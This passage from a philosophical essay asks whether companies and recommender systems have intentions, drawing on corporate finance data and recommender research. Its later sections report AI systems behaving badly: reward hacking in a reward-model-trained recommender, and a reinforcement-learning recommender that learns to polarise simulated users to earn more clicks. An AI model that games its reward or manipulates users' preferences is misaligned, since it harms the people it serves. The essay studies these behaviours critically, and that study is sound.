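The evidence about chimpanzees and children helps to explain how people became able to form organisations, but it does not show whether those organisations have intentions. Spiegel's account also faces the discursive dilemma. She allows for rules more complex than unanimity, and some, such as the premise-based procedure, can produce a decision that none of the hunters supports. She can refuse to call that decision the group's intention, but the hunters may still act on it. Her claim that members must at least share a wish to belong to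 the group is also too strong for companies, because Pettit's reluctant worker may much prefer to be elsewhere and still do what the company requires.

### Two companies and the checklist

None of these replies implies that every company has intentions. Much depends on how a particular company makes decisions, as two imaginary companies illustrate.

In the first case, the board passes a resolution to build the factory, and the managers regularly compare progress with the plan. When the bank refuses a loan, the board tells the finance director to look for a partner or a building to lease. It rejects a special dividend that would use up the money for the factory. When the company's largest customer goes bankrupt, the board reconsiders its demand forecast.

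In the second company, the departments pursue their own targets and nobody compares their plans. The sales department promises delivery within two days because this wins orders. The purchasing department keeps little stock because storage is expensive. Deliveries are late every year, and a customer might well say that the company wants to annoy people.

| | Company with a deliberating board | Company with uncoordinated departments |
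|---|---|---|
| Representation of the outcome | Yes, in the resolution and the plans based on it | Only within each department |
| Commitment over time | Yes, the board keeps to the plan and rejects options that conflict with it | Only within each department, and their plans conflict |
| Flexible choice of means | Yes, it looks for other ways to get the factory | Only for departmental targets |
| Sensitivity to reasons | Yes, as long as bad news reaches the board | Weak, because nobody acts on evidence that the plans conflict |
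| A goal of its own | Partly, since the board can adopt and drop goals within limits that owners and the law set | No |

The first company plausibly has an intention of its own. In the second, each department might have one by the same standard, but the company as a whole does not intend to deliver either late or on time. People also sometimes make conflicting plans, as when someone accepts two invitations for the same evening, but a person who notices the conflict normally gives up one of the plans. Nobody in the second company is responsible for noticing conflicts between the departments' plans.

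Having a board is not enough to give a corporation intentions of its own. If the founder makes every decision and the directors simply sign, the intention may be only the founder's. Pettit says that a group under a dictator may really be an individual agent whom others have agreed to empower. The claim that a corporation has its own intentions is strongest where no single person's wishes explain the decisions, and where new directors take over existing plans and revise them for reasons their predecessors would have recognised.

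A company staffed by AI systems would raise similar questions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) discusses large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, a system more capable than large organisations of people. Pettit's condition that members knowingly go along with the group applies to human groups. He accepts that bees form a group agent although they have no discretion over their parts in it, so an automated company could presumably be an agent even if none of its AI systems had intentions.

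Moen's objection would depend on whether the AI systems had aims of their own. If they all pursued only the company's goals, none would reject a sound forecast to block a factory. If they had competing aims, an observer might have to explain the company's decisions by looking at each system, as Moen recommends for the members of a human board.

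## What do firms hold steady, and does it show a goal?

Outsiders rarely see a board's minutes, but listed companies publish their accounts, and economists have searched them for targets since the 1950s, mainly in dividends and debt. Both are plausible controlled variables, because profits, losses and new investments keep disturbing them and managers can counteract the changes.

### Dividends that lag behind earnings

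In 1956 the economist John Lintner published a study based on interviews with managers at 28 companies. The managers usually started from last year's dividend and asked whether to change it. They had in mind a share of earnings that they wanted to pay out in the long run, but they moved towards it gradually, because they disliked making increases that they might have to reverse. Lintner expressed this as an equation:

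change in dividend = *c*(*rE* − *D*),

where *D* is last year's dividend, *E* is this year's earnings, *r* is the target share and *c* is the speed of adjustment, the fraction of the gap that the company closes each year.

Suppose a company aims to pay out half its earnings as dividends (*r* = 0.5) and each year closes 30 per cent of the gap between its dividend and that target (*c* = 0.3). Its earnings rise from 100 to 140 and stay there, so its target dividend rises from 50 to 70.

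| Year | Gap to close | Increase | Dividend | Share of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 20 | 6 | 56 | 40% |
| 2 | 14 | 4.2 | 60.2 | 43% |
| 3 | 9.8 | 2.9 | 63.1 | 45% |

The gap halves about every two years. A proportional controller like the one described earlier always leaves some error, but this company adds each correction to the last one, so the gap eventually disappears.

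In the first year the company lets the share of earnings it pays out fall from 50 to 40 per cent, because it doesn't want the dividend to jump. It keeps the dividend steady over a year or two and the share steady over a decade. Managers' priorities seem to have moved towards the dividend since Lintner's time. In a survey of 384 managers published in 2005, 94 per cent said they tried to avoid cutting the dividend, and the share of earnings was no longer their main decision.

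Lintner's equation also fits a board that always pays exactly half of a weighted average of earnings, in which this year counts for 30 per cent, last year for 21 per cent, the year before for 14.7 per cent, and so on. The first dividend after the rise is then 0.5 × (0.3 × 140 + 0.7 × 100) = 56, and the later ones also match the table. The dividend record therefore can't show whether a board is slow to reach its target or always meets a target that changes gradually.

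Either way, this is good evidence of control. A dividend changes only when the board declares a different one, so it doesn't drift back to its old path by itself. The interviews also show how the control works. Managers look at earnings, compare the dividend with what they think it should be, and adjust it.

### Debt and the toss of a coin

Debt is harder to interpret. A company's debt ratio, or leverage, is its debt divided by its assets. According to the trade-off theory of corporate finance, companies should have a target for it, because interest payments reduce their tax but too much debt can bankrupt them. Flannery and Rangan (2006), in *Partial adjustment toward target capital structures*, fitted a model of gradual adjustment like Lintner's and estimated that the typical company closes about a third of the gap between its actual and target debt ratios each year.

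In *Target Behavior and Financing*, Chang and Dasgupta (2009) generated samples of firms whose financing did not depend on a target or on their current debt. These samples reproduced much of the published evidence for targets. They concluded that several of the existing tests had no power to reject other explanations.

For example, a firm with assets of 100 and debts of 80 needs 15 of new money and tosses a coin to decide whether to borrow it or sell shares. If it borrows, its debt ratio rises to 95/115, or 82.6 per cent. If it sells shares, the ratio falls to 80/115, or 69.6 per cent. On average, the ratio falls to 76.1 per cent, which is 13 per cent of the way from 80 per cent to 50 per cent, although nobody chose 50 per cent as a target.

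More generally, let *d* be the debt ratio, *k* the new money as a fraction of assets, and *p* the probability that the firm borrows it. The expected ratio after the financing is (*d* + *pk*)/(1 + *k*), so the expected change is

*k*/(1 + *k*) × (*p* − *d*).

This has the same form as Lintner's equation, with *k*/(1 + *k*) as the speed of adjustment and *p* as the apparent target. The old mix moves towards *p* simply because new money dilutes it.

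### Looking for the correction itself

To separate dilution from control, researchers can look at what firms do as well as where their debt ratios end up. A firm with a target should be more likely to borrow when its debt is below the target, and more likely to sell shares when its debt is above it. Maroney, Wang and Hassan (2019), in *Incorporating Active Adjustment into a Financing Based Model of Capital Structure*, added this tendency to the random model. If θ measures its strength and *d*\* is the target, the speed of adjustment becomes

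*k*/(1 + *k*) × [1 + θ*d*\*(1 − *d*\*)].

With θ = 0, only dilution remains. For an average firm in their American data from 1970 to 2010, *k* was 0.147 and *d*\* was 0.437, so dilution alone would close 12.8 per cent of the gap each year. Their estimate of θ, 5.36, raises the speed to 29.7 per cent. They also ran the calculations on 1,000 simulated samples of randomly financed firms.

| | Real firms | Randomly financed firms |
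|---|---|---|
| Speed of adjustment, conventional method | 35% a year | 36% a year |
| Speed of adjustment, new method | 30% a year | 19% a year |
| Variation that the new model explains | 30% | 2% |

The conventional method could not distinguish real firms from random ones. The new method could, but it also found some targeting in the random firms, which had none. It is therefore fairer to compare 30 per cent with 19 per cent than with the 13 per cent that dilution should produce. Hoque and Li (2026), in *Is firm leverage target adjustment mechanically determined by other financial behaviours?*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. Investment, cash holdings, share issues and profitability accounted for 45 per cent of the adjustment towards targets, and a substantial part of the rest was active.

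These estimates have two weaknesses. Nobody observes the targets, so Maroney and colleagues inferred them from each firm's average debt and from features such as its size and profitability. They also needed accounts from consecutive years, so firms that collapsed under their debts dropped out of the data just when their failure to correct those debts was clearest.

Acquisitions paid for with debt provide more direct evidence, because they suddenly raise a company's debt ratio. *Do firms have leverage targets?* (2009) found that managers reversed more than 75 per cent of this increase within five years. Dilution at 12.8 per cent a year would remove only about half of it in that time. But managers choose their acquisitions, and they may have planned the repayments before they borrowed.

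Heath and Sertsios, in *Profitability and Financial Leverage*, studied an outside event that gave some firms more market power. Those firms' profits rose and stayed higher. If they had passively kept part of the extra profit each year, their debt ratios should have kept falling. Instead the ratios fell for a while and then gradually returned to their earlier level. The lasting rise in profits is close to the sustained disturbance that a test for control requires, and the study is the best evidence here that firms control their debt. But this result is an average, and firms differed by size. Large firms moved gradually towards a new target, while small firms reduced their debt.

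Firm size matters in other data too. *More Frequent Than You Think* (He, DeMarzo and Xu, 2026) counts smaller adjustments than earlier studies did and measures gross flows of money, so a firm that borrows 50 and repays 50 in the same year has acted twice, even though it shows no net change. By this count, firms adjust their financing far more often than economists had thought. Small firms are still slow to act, while the largest 1 per cent behave as if adjusting cost almost nothing.

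However, a firm that often adjusts its debt may not be correcting it toward a target. Firms that frequently issue debt should find it cheap to keep to one. *Tradeoff Theory and Leverage Dynamics of High-Frequency Debt Issuers* tested whether the more profitable of these firms move to higher debt ratios when they actively raise their debt, as trade-off theory predicts, and rejected the prediction.

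DeAngelo (2022) argues in *The Capital Structure Puzzle* that firms care mainly about reliable access to money, so they borrow when they want to invest and repay when they can. Suppose one firm borrows 10 per cent of its assets in every odd-numbered year and repays it the next year, while another does the same with 30 per cent. Their debt ratios average 5 and 15 per cent, and a statistician could easily mistake these averages for targets. On this account, the debt ratio is like a furnace's gas consumption, which the thermostat restores to its old level only when the room needs heat. Researchers could test this by checking whether firms' debt ratios stop returning to their old level after the firms gain a new, dependable source of funds. If they do, the ratio was only a means to something else.

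### Search when results fall short

*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March, gives a different account of what companies regulate. In it, a firm has several goals, covering things like sales, inventory and profit, and each has an aspiration level, a result that managers regard as good enough. While results stay above that level, the firm follows its usual procedures. When they fall below it, managers search for a solution. They look first near the symptom and near what they already do, and they stop at the first option that seems acceptable. If they keep failing, they lower the aspiration level.

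The aspiration also changes with experience. In a simple model, it is a weighted average of the previous aspiration, the firm's latest result and the results of comparable firms. If these are profit margins of 10, 6 and 8 per cent, with illustrative weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new aspiration is 8.4 per cent. The shortfall drops from 4 percentage points to 2.4, although the firm's performance has not improved.

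Lintner's company corrects its dividend whether it is too high or too low, but control in a firm like Cyert and March's is one-sided, because the firm acts mainly on bad news. It also tends to deal with its goals one at a time, so it can solve a sales problem in a way that creates an inventory problem and only later notice the conflict.

Toshiba's personal-computer division partly fits Cyert and March's account. When its forecast fell short of the president's challenge, it turned to the parts deals it was already doing. But the president kept the challenge high, so it didn't come down to meet the results, although their account suggests it would.

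Surveys of financial executives support this account. In *Presidential Address*, Graham (2022) found that corporate financial practice is conservative and simple, and fits "satisficing", which means looking for an acceptable option instead of the best one. Managers use simple rules to make small improvements, and keep the rules that have worked well enough. DeAngelo adds that most managers trust their own forecasts for only two or three years, but calculating the best debt ratio precisely would require reliable forecasts much further ahead.

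### Survival without a plan

If managers know so little, the order in their accounts may come from competition. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that competition can produce this order without anyone intending to maximise profit, because firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they choose at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where travellers will still be driving later. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic will change even if no traveller changes direction.

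Long success is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have again won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Nobody can tell how much P&G's 70 years of rising dividends owe to good management without knowing how many companies tried to do the same and failed.

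Alchian did not deny that people in business have purposes. He thought they imitate successful firms and learn by trial and error, and that many conventional mark-ups and accounting ratios copy what once worked for someone. A firm might therefore hold its debt near 40 per cent because a successful rival did, without knowing why it worked. His argument leaves enough room for purpose that economists on opposite sides have adopted it. Levallois notes in *One analogy can hide another* (2009) that evolutionary economists claim Alchian's paper as a founding text, while mainstream economists use it to defend the assumption that firms maximise.

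Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder took the argument further in a 1993 experiment with "zero-intelligence" traders, computer programs that made random bids and offers in a simulated auction. Buyers could not bid more than an item was worth to them, and sellers could not accept less than it cost them. With this restriction, the programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did. Without it, they did much worse in some markets. The restriction prevented losing trades, and the rest of the result came mostly from the auction matching high bids with low offers.

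The experiment shows that an orderly result can come from the rules under which people act. It doesn't show that real traders lack goals, since the people in it were trying to make money and achieved similar results. Rules may have the same effect inside a company. If a loan agreement caps debt at half of assets, the firm's debt may stay just below half whatever its managers prefer. The obvious test is to see what happens to the debt when the agreement expires.

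However, selection does not explain all the evidence on targets. It explains changes in a population, such as the apparent price rise among bakeries when the cheapest ones closed, but not why a surviving firm's debt ratio falls after a disturbance and then returns to its earlier level. Selection may explain why firms have routines that restore the ratio, if firms that let their debts grow unchecked tended to fail. In that case, a firm could have a real control tendency that nobody designed.

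### Whose target is it?

Even where a company clearly corrects its dividend, the goal may belong to its managers. In *A Lintner Model of Dividends and Managerial Rents*, Lambrecht and Myers (2010) model managers who try to take as much as they can from the firm. Shareholders will intervene if managers take too much, so managers have to raise dividends in step with their own gains. Managers also dislike risk and get used to a certain income, so they smooth what they take, which smooths the dividend too. The result is Lintner's equation, but the company in this model has no payout goal. If shareholders lost the power to intervene, these managers would let the dividend fall and keep their own income steady.

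Individual executives seem to have a large influence on how much debt a company takes on. DeAngelo notes that Henry Ford and Alfred Sloan of General Motors followed very different financial policies at the same time in the same industry. Roberto Goizueta changed Coca-Cola from a company cautious about debt to one that borrowed aggressively to make acquisitions. These are selected cases, and larger studies disagree about how much managers' personal styles matter. But a debt target that changes when a new executive arrives is better evidence of that executive's intention than of the company's.

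A target that survives changes of management is more likely to be the company's own, but a company could keep to it without intending to. A spreadsheet containing Lintner's formula would produce dividends of 56, 60.2 and 63.1 as reliably as a thoughtful board. If the next increase would break a promise to the company's lenders, the spreadsheet would still calculate the same increase. A board that intended to reach the target without breaking the promise would postpone the increase, renegotiate the loan or look for the money elsewhere. Averages over thousands of firms mostly hide such decisions, so evidence of intention has to come from the records of particular companies.

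## What does a recommender system aim at?

Engineers write a recommender's objective down as a formula, whereas economists have to infer a company's targets from its accounts. The formula alone doesn't determine what the system aims at, because the feed also depends on what the software has learned and on the staff who keep adjusting it.

### How a feed ranks its items

X (2026), the social network formerly called Twitter, has published much of the code for its "For You" feed. When a user opens the app, the software gathers recent posts from accounts she follows, along with posts from elsewhere that resemble what she has responded to before. It removes duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts she has blocked. A neural network then uses her history of likes, replies and shares to estimate the probability that she will take each of 15 actions on each remaining post, from liking it to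 reporting it. The software adds these up:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the action).

Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. The system then makes a few adjustments, such as lowering the scores of repeated posts by one author, and puts the posts with the highest scores in the feed.

The probabilities come from supervised learning, in which engineers adjust a model until its predictions match what users did in the past. The weights are a separate choice. According to NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm?*, a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75 retweets in 2023, and a like counted as half a retweet. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5. An invented example shows what such a cut can do if the weight of a like stays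 at 0.5.

| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score with replies at 13.5 | Score with replies at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.235 | 0.15 |
| Political argument | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

The argument ranks first under the old weight and the photo ranks first under the new one, although the model's predictions about the user are the same. Two users' feeds can even use different weights on the same day. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that the code released in 2025 contained only default values, and that X could set different values for different experimental groups while the system ran.

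Recommender systems learn some preferences that nobody programmed as a weight or a written rule. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the media researcher Gregor Wiedemann pointed out that a model trained on likes, replies and reposts learns to favour whatever attracts them, including insults and outrage.

A company may also run several recommenders with different objectives. Services funded by advertising often use one system to choose the content and another to choose the adverts (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*). It may therefore be wrong to say that the system choosing the videos aims at revenue, even if the company runs it for revenue.

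### Why the horizon matters

A system that scores each post by the user's next response ignores how the post affects her later responses. A reinforcement learning algorithm instead tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward over time. Its horizon is how far ahead it counts rewards.

Suppose a viewer clicks item A with probability 0.4 every time it appears. She clicks item B with probability 0.1, but seeing it once raises her probability of clicking later items to 0.75.

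| Number of recommendations | Expected clicks from showing A every time | Expected clicks from showing B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.1 + 9 × 0.75 = 6.85 |

Engineers often discount later rewards, which shortens the horizon in practice. If each click counted 40% as much as a click one step earlier, A would still score higher over ten recommendations, 0.67 to 0.60.

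B could be the first episode of a good serial, or a post that makes the viewer furious with her political opponents. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so a long horizon is not in itself manipulation, but it does allow the algorithm to score higher by changing the viewer, whether or not she would welcome the change.

Such changes can occur even with a short horizon. If B appears by chance, a system that predicts only the next click will still learn that this viewer now clicks on similar items, and show her more of them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that even a temporary campaign can alter a feed after it ends, because the system learns from responses it would not otherwise have seen.

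According to *RecoMind* (2025), supervised systems that predict immediate responses can make feeds repetitive and narrow, but moving an existing system to reinforcement learning is expensive and risky. The Chinese video app Kuaishou has moved to a recommender trained partly by reinforcement learning, which it tested on its two busiest feeds, according to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). One version used a reward model, which estimates how much users will like each option, to choose among the results. This version raised time in the app by 0.54 per cent on one feed and 1.24 per cent on the other, and a seven-day retention measure by 0.05 and 0.08 per cent.

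A policy trained with a reward model can learn to score well on the model's estimate without doing what the estimate was supposed to measure, a problem called reward hacking. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives this risk as one reason for training the next version on real users' responses. This training again increased the time users spent in the app.

Pinterest lengthened its recommender's time horizon differently. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how the company's engineers scored past recommendations by what happened later, such as whether the user explored more or took up a new interest. The ranking system now balances predictions of these outcomes against immediate engagement. Much of the foresight here comes from the engineers, because they decided which later outcomes should count.

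### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether an algorithm with a long horizon would learn to change its users. They simulated five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and gave each user separate probabilities of clicking on posts from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. For the strongly left-wing user, these probabilities were 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The algorithm made 30 recommendations per session and got one point for each click.

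Whenever a left-wing user in the simulation saw a right-wing post, her probability of clicking on left-wing posts rose on average, up to a limit of 0.75. Right-wing users responded to left-wing posts in the same way, but nothing polarised the centrist.

The algorithm used Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. For left-wing users, it learned a policy with three phases:

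1. In the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and the user's clicks revealed her leanings.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, although she rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which she now clicked on more often.

It did the reverse with right-wing users, and the pattern also appeared with simulated users that were not part of its training. For the centrist user, its recommendations mostly followed existing tastes.

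A rough calculation shows why this increases clicks. If the strongly left-wing user sees only left-wing posts, she clicks on about 30 × 0.4 = 12. Now suppose that each right-wing post she sees multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing ones by 1.1, an invented figure. Seven right-wing posts get only 0.7 clicks but raise that probability to its limit of 0.75. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, then get 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18.

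Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. Like Kenton's definition of an agent, this compares a policy with what would have developed under different conditions. It does not require the system to represent the user's opinions. The algorithm in the study recorded only six numbers about each user: how many posts from each source it had shown her and how many of them she had clicked. The study is therefore evidence that a recommender can polarise people to its own advantage without representing polarisation, which makes it weak evidence of an intention to polarise.

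The study is also not evidence that real feeds polarise people, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the effect into their simulated users. They based it on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, but real users might get annoyed and close the app. The study does show that Q-learning can find and use such an effect if one exists. By comparison, the algorithm did not apply the same routine to the centrist, where doing so would not have increased its reward.

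A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck to the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans found this worrying, because the algorithm kept settling on tampering even though a safer policy would have done about as well. But random choice would show a left-wing user about three right-wing posts in the first ten, so this policy polarised its users a little too. The comparison therefore does not show how well a recommender could do without polarising anyone.

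### Hidden incentives and changing tastes

Engineers can try to prevent tampering by rewarding only the next response. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that this can fail. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the algorithm's performance, and hidden if the algorithm would not learn that behaviour however long it trained. For example, a news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks could improve its score by driving away readers who are hard to predict. If its training never connects its choices with which readers return, that incentive is present but hidden.

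Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an algorithm plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now but adds a full point to the next round. An algorithm rewarded only for the current round should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then ran many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better and spread, so in large populations cooperation often took over, even though each copy still trained on immediate reward alone. Alchian described the same kind of selection among firms.

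In a simulated news service, the same procedure made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Krueger and colleagues had designed the simulation to allow such changes, and only the more accurate recommenders increased them. Moving the copies between environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked as a remedy in the game but not in the news service.

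A company that tests many versions of its feed and keeps the ones with the best retention may be doing something similar by hand. Even if every version is short-sighted, the ones it keeps could still be good at changing their users, and someone who looked only at the training objective would miss this.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how changes in users' tastes can inflate a recommender's apparent success in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their simulated users gradually adopted tastes that the feed served well. The researchers scored each recommender by both the users' tastes at the time and their original tastes.

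| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long horizon, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon recommender performed best when judged by the tastes it had helped to produce and worst when judged by the original ones. Carroll and colleagues propose that companies use past data to predict shifts in taste before they launch a new recommender, and compare them with "natural" shifts, the shifts that random recommendations would cause. They acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon algorithm would gain from changing users' tastes, and that nobody had yet measured how much harmful change occurs in practice.

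In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that people welcome some changes in their tastes. Someone who dislikes mushrooms may wish she liked them. To distinguish welcome changes from manipulation, a system would need to know her preferences about her own preferences, or meta-preferences. This is a good objection to penalising every shift in taste. Amy Russell's ADHD videos led to a diagnosis before they became a nuisance, and a random feed would be a poor standard for either period. But as Ashton and Franklin admit, a recommender might also change people's meta-preferences.

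More recent research still relies on models of how users change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) relates the problem to performative prediction, the study of predictions that alter the data on which an algorithm trains. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) looked for policies that balance clicks against harmful content when recommendations affect people's interests. Their policies did better than the alternatives on both clicks and harm in a test that started from real film data, but the researchers' model still determined how users' interests changed.

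### Whose aim is it?

A training objective is only a formula, so it cannot intend anything. Any intention must belong to something that uses the formula, such as the learned policy, the company that sets and revises the objective, or the whole system including its users.

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook rates a piece of software, a video recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise watch time, on eight dimensions of agency. It scores high on goal-directedness and on how well its parts work together, and fairly high on learning and flexibility. It scores lower on autonomy and coherence over time, because it acts only when a user prompts it, and very low on embodiment and reflecting on its goals. Crook thinks this profile is risky because people recognise agents partly by their bodies and self-started movement, so they may be less careful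 with a recommender than with a person equally good at getting their attention.

He gives four conditions under which the profile helps to explain a harm:

1. The user suffers the harm because she acts against her own considered goals while using the system.
2. The system behaves as if it were maximising a measure whose value depends on her acting against those goals.
3. Without the system's agent-like abilities, the harm would have been absent or less severe.
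4. If she had recognised the system as an agent, the harm would also have been absent or less severe.

Crook argues that digital addiction plausibly meets all four conditions. He regards the fourth as the most contentious, since the only evidence for it is that people respond differently to a system when researchers describe it differently. The second condition is doubtful too. Watch time counts an hour the viewer is glad of the same as an hour she regrets. The goals of more viewing and more regretted viewing therefore predict the same behaviour as long as viewers usually regret the extra viewing. They would predict different behaviour for a film student who has decided to watch more, because a system that maximised regretted viewing would have no reason to recommend films she is glad to see. Even if this condition holds, its "as if" wording supports only an as-if intention.

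In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that an AI system can have minimal agency because it is distinct from its surroundings and acts by itself according to a goal. But she argues that the goal belongs to the people and institutions behind the system. In her example, software that monitors a patient's mental health may learn its own ways to spot warning signs. These are sub-goals of the designers' goal, which is to get the patient to seek help.

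This fits a recommender's objective well, but is a worse fit for what the system learns to do to serve it. If a real feed raised clicks by polarising its users, the engineers might be appalled to find out, so polarisation would be a sub-goal that no human had chosen. As with employees, the origin of a goal also doesn't settle whose goal it is. A better reason to deny that X's ranking model has a goal of its own is that it cannot reconsider one. The weights that set the feed's objective are outside the model, so when X cut the weight on replies, the model could keep making the same kind of predictions while the feed served a different objective.

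The broadest candidate is the recommender together with its users. In *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021) call a system a social machine if some of its parts are people whose interactions pass through a shared infrastructure. In the ESP game, for instance, two strangers see the same picture and each tries to guess which word the other will use for it. The players want to score points, while the game as a whole produces accurate labels for huge numbers of images. Cristianini and colleagues argue that a recommender and its users likewise form an autonomous, goal-driven agent, because the combined system chooses its own actions and does better than chance at achieving some outcome, such as keeping people on the site.

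They are right that nobody could explain a feed from the software alone, since its behaviour depends on millions of users' choices. But they adopt Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, which counts side effects as goals. Doing better than chance also shows little, since even a thermostat does that. If users are part of the system, a feed that polarises them is adjusting itself rather than tampering with someone else. Users may also work against the system's supposed goal, as Russell did when she skipped ADHD videos.

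The three candidates do differently on the checklist for intention.

| | Learned policy | Software and users together | Company with its recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation of the outcome | Partly, as predicted responses or future reward | No shared one | Yes, in its metrics and plans |
| Commitment over time | Weak, it chooses afresh at each step | No, users follow their own plans | Yes, if managers keep to a plan |
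| Flexible choice of means | Yes, among the available items, but otherwise only through retraining | Yes, but through uncoordinated choices | Yes, including new signals and features |
| Sensitivity to reasons | Only to data about responses | Only in individual users | Yes, if staff act on what they find |
| A goal of its own | No | No | Partly, as with other companies |

Kasirzadeh and Evans's algorithm comes closest to having a plan, because it gives up clicks early in the session to get more later. But like a chess program, it is not bound by any earlier decision.

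The company is the most plausible holder of an intention, but only for outcomes that its staff have in mind. If a feed polarises people and nobody at the company knows, perhaps no one intends the polarisation. If the staff find out and keep the system's weights because the feed gets many clicks, they are closer to Anscombe's man who knowingly pumps poisoned water.

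## Do recommenders in use behave like control systems?

Simulations cannot settle whether a recommender in use would pass Powers's test for a controlled variable. That takes experiments on real platforms.

### A reminder to go to sleep

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Shilei Luo, Song Yao and Dennis Zhang, describes an experiment that one of China's largest short-video apps, with over 400 million daily users, ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. To reduce unhealthy late-night use and look responsible, the platform had asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers, as if talking to a friend, that it was late and time for bed.

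The platform randomly assigned 10 per cent of its users to a treatment group. When one of them opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the software added a constant to the score of every sleep-reminder video, so that one that would normally rank too low could enter the feed. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared. An average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the change was tiny.

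Luo, Yao and Zhang compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75 per cent more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18 per cent more overall. Only about 18 per cent of the treatment group received a reminder, and the researchers estimate that it nearly doubled those people's late-night use. In each of the eight weeks after the campaign, the treatment group's late-night use was still between 3.6 and 6.9 per cent higher. Its overall use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks.

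Because the assignment was random, the reminders almost certainly caused the increase. There was no effect on users who never opened the app during those hours, or on time spent on live streams, which the experiment's ranking change did not cover.

### Did the feed fight back?

Late-night use did not fall during the company's campaign of bedtime reminders, so the feed had no loss to make up. This counts against describing the feed as a control system in which late-night use is the controlled variable and the reminder is the disturbance. A thermostat set to 20 degrees doesn't respond to an open window by heating the room to 23 and keeping it above 20 for two months.

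A system that ranks videos by score also has no set level of use to return to. If new data improve the scores, people may watch more.

Luo, Yao and Zhang think the reminders provided such data. Suppose the software underestimates a viewer's interest in celebrities. It then rarely shows her celebrity videos, so it collects few responses that could correct the estimate. The boost interrupts this cycle by putting a celebrity in her feed. She watches, and her response enters the training data. On this account, the campaign revealed a taste she already had, and the algorithm then showed her more of what she liked.

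The make-up of the feeds supports this explanation. Among 38 categories of video, those that gained most tended to be ones fans of celebrity videos already saw often. Games, for example, rose from 3.9 to about 4.1 per cent of recommendations, while the share of videos about books fell slightly. Both changes lasted through the eight weeks after the boost ended.

Viewers became more likely to play recommended videos in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. If the clips had worked as advertisements that made people want more celebrity videos, the increase should have been concentrated in celebrity-related videos. The researchers infer that the software had also become better at choosing videos within each category. Viewers who had grown fonder of the app would have behaved in much the same way, but they might also have watched more live streams, and they did not.

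The explanation is plausible but unproven, since the evidence comes from feeds and viewing records rather than from the model's internal updates. The average user already received about eight celebrity videos a day, so it is surprising that the software could learn so much from one more. The explanation also predicts the largest changes among users who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates roughly fit that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Still, neither advertising nor a general liking for the app would mean that the feed had acted to maintain late-night use.

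The gradual decline of the effect could be a return to a set level, but it would also occur if newer viewing data outweighed the data from the campaign or if people lost interest. A better test would use something that does cut viewing, such as an automatic pause at 1 a.m. for randomly chosen users. If the software controlled viewing time, it would change those users' feeds so that they made up the lost minutes at other hours.

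### Bots with a partisan history

Critics say YouTube's recommender draws people towards political extremes. But people who watch extreme videos may have wanted them anyway, so researchers need to know what those viewers would have watched without the recommendations, and what the recommender would have shown them without their own choices.
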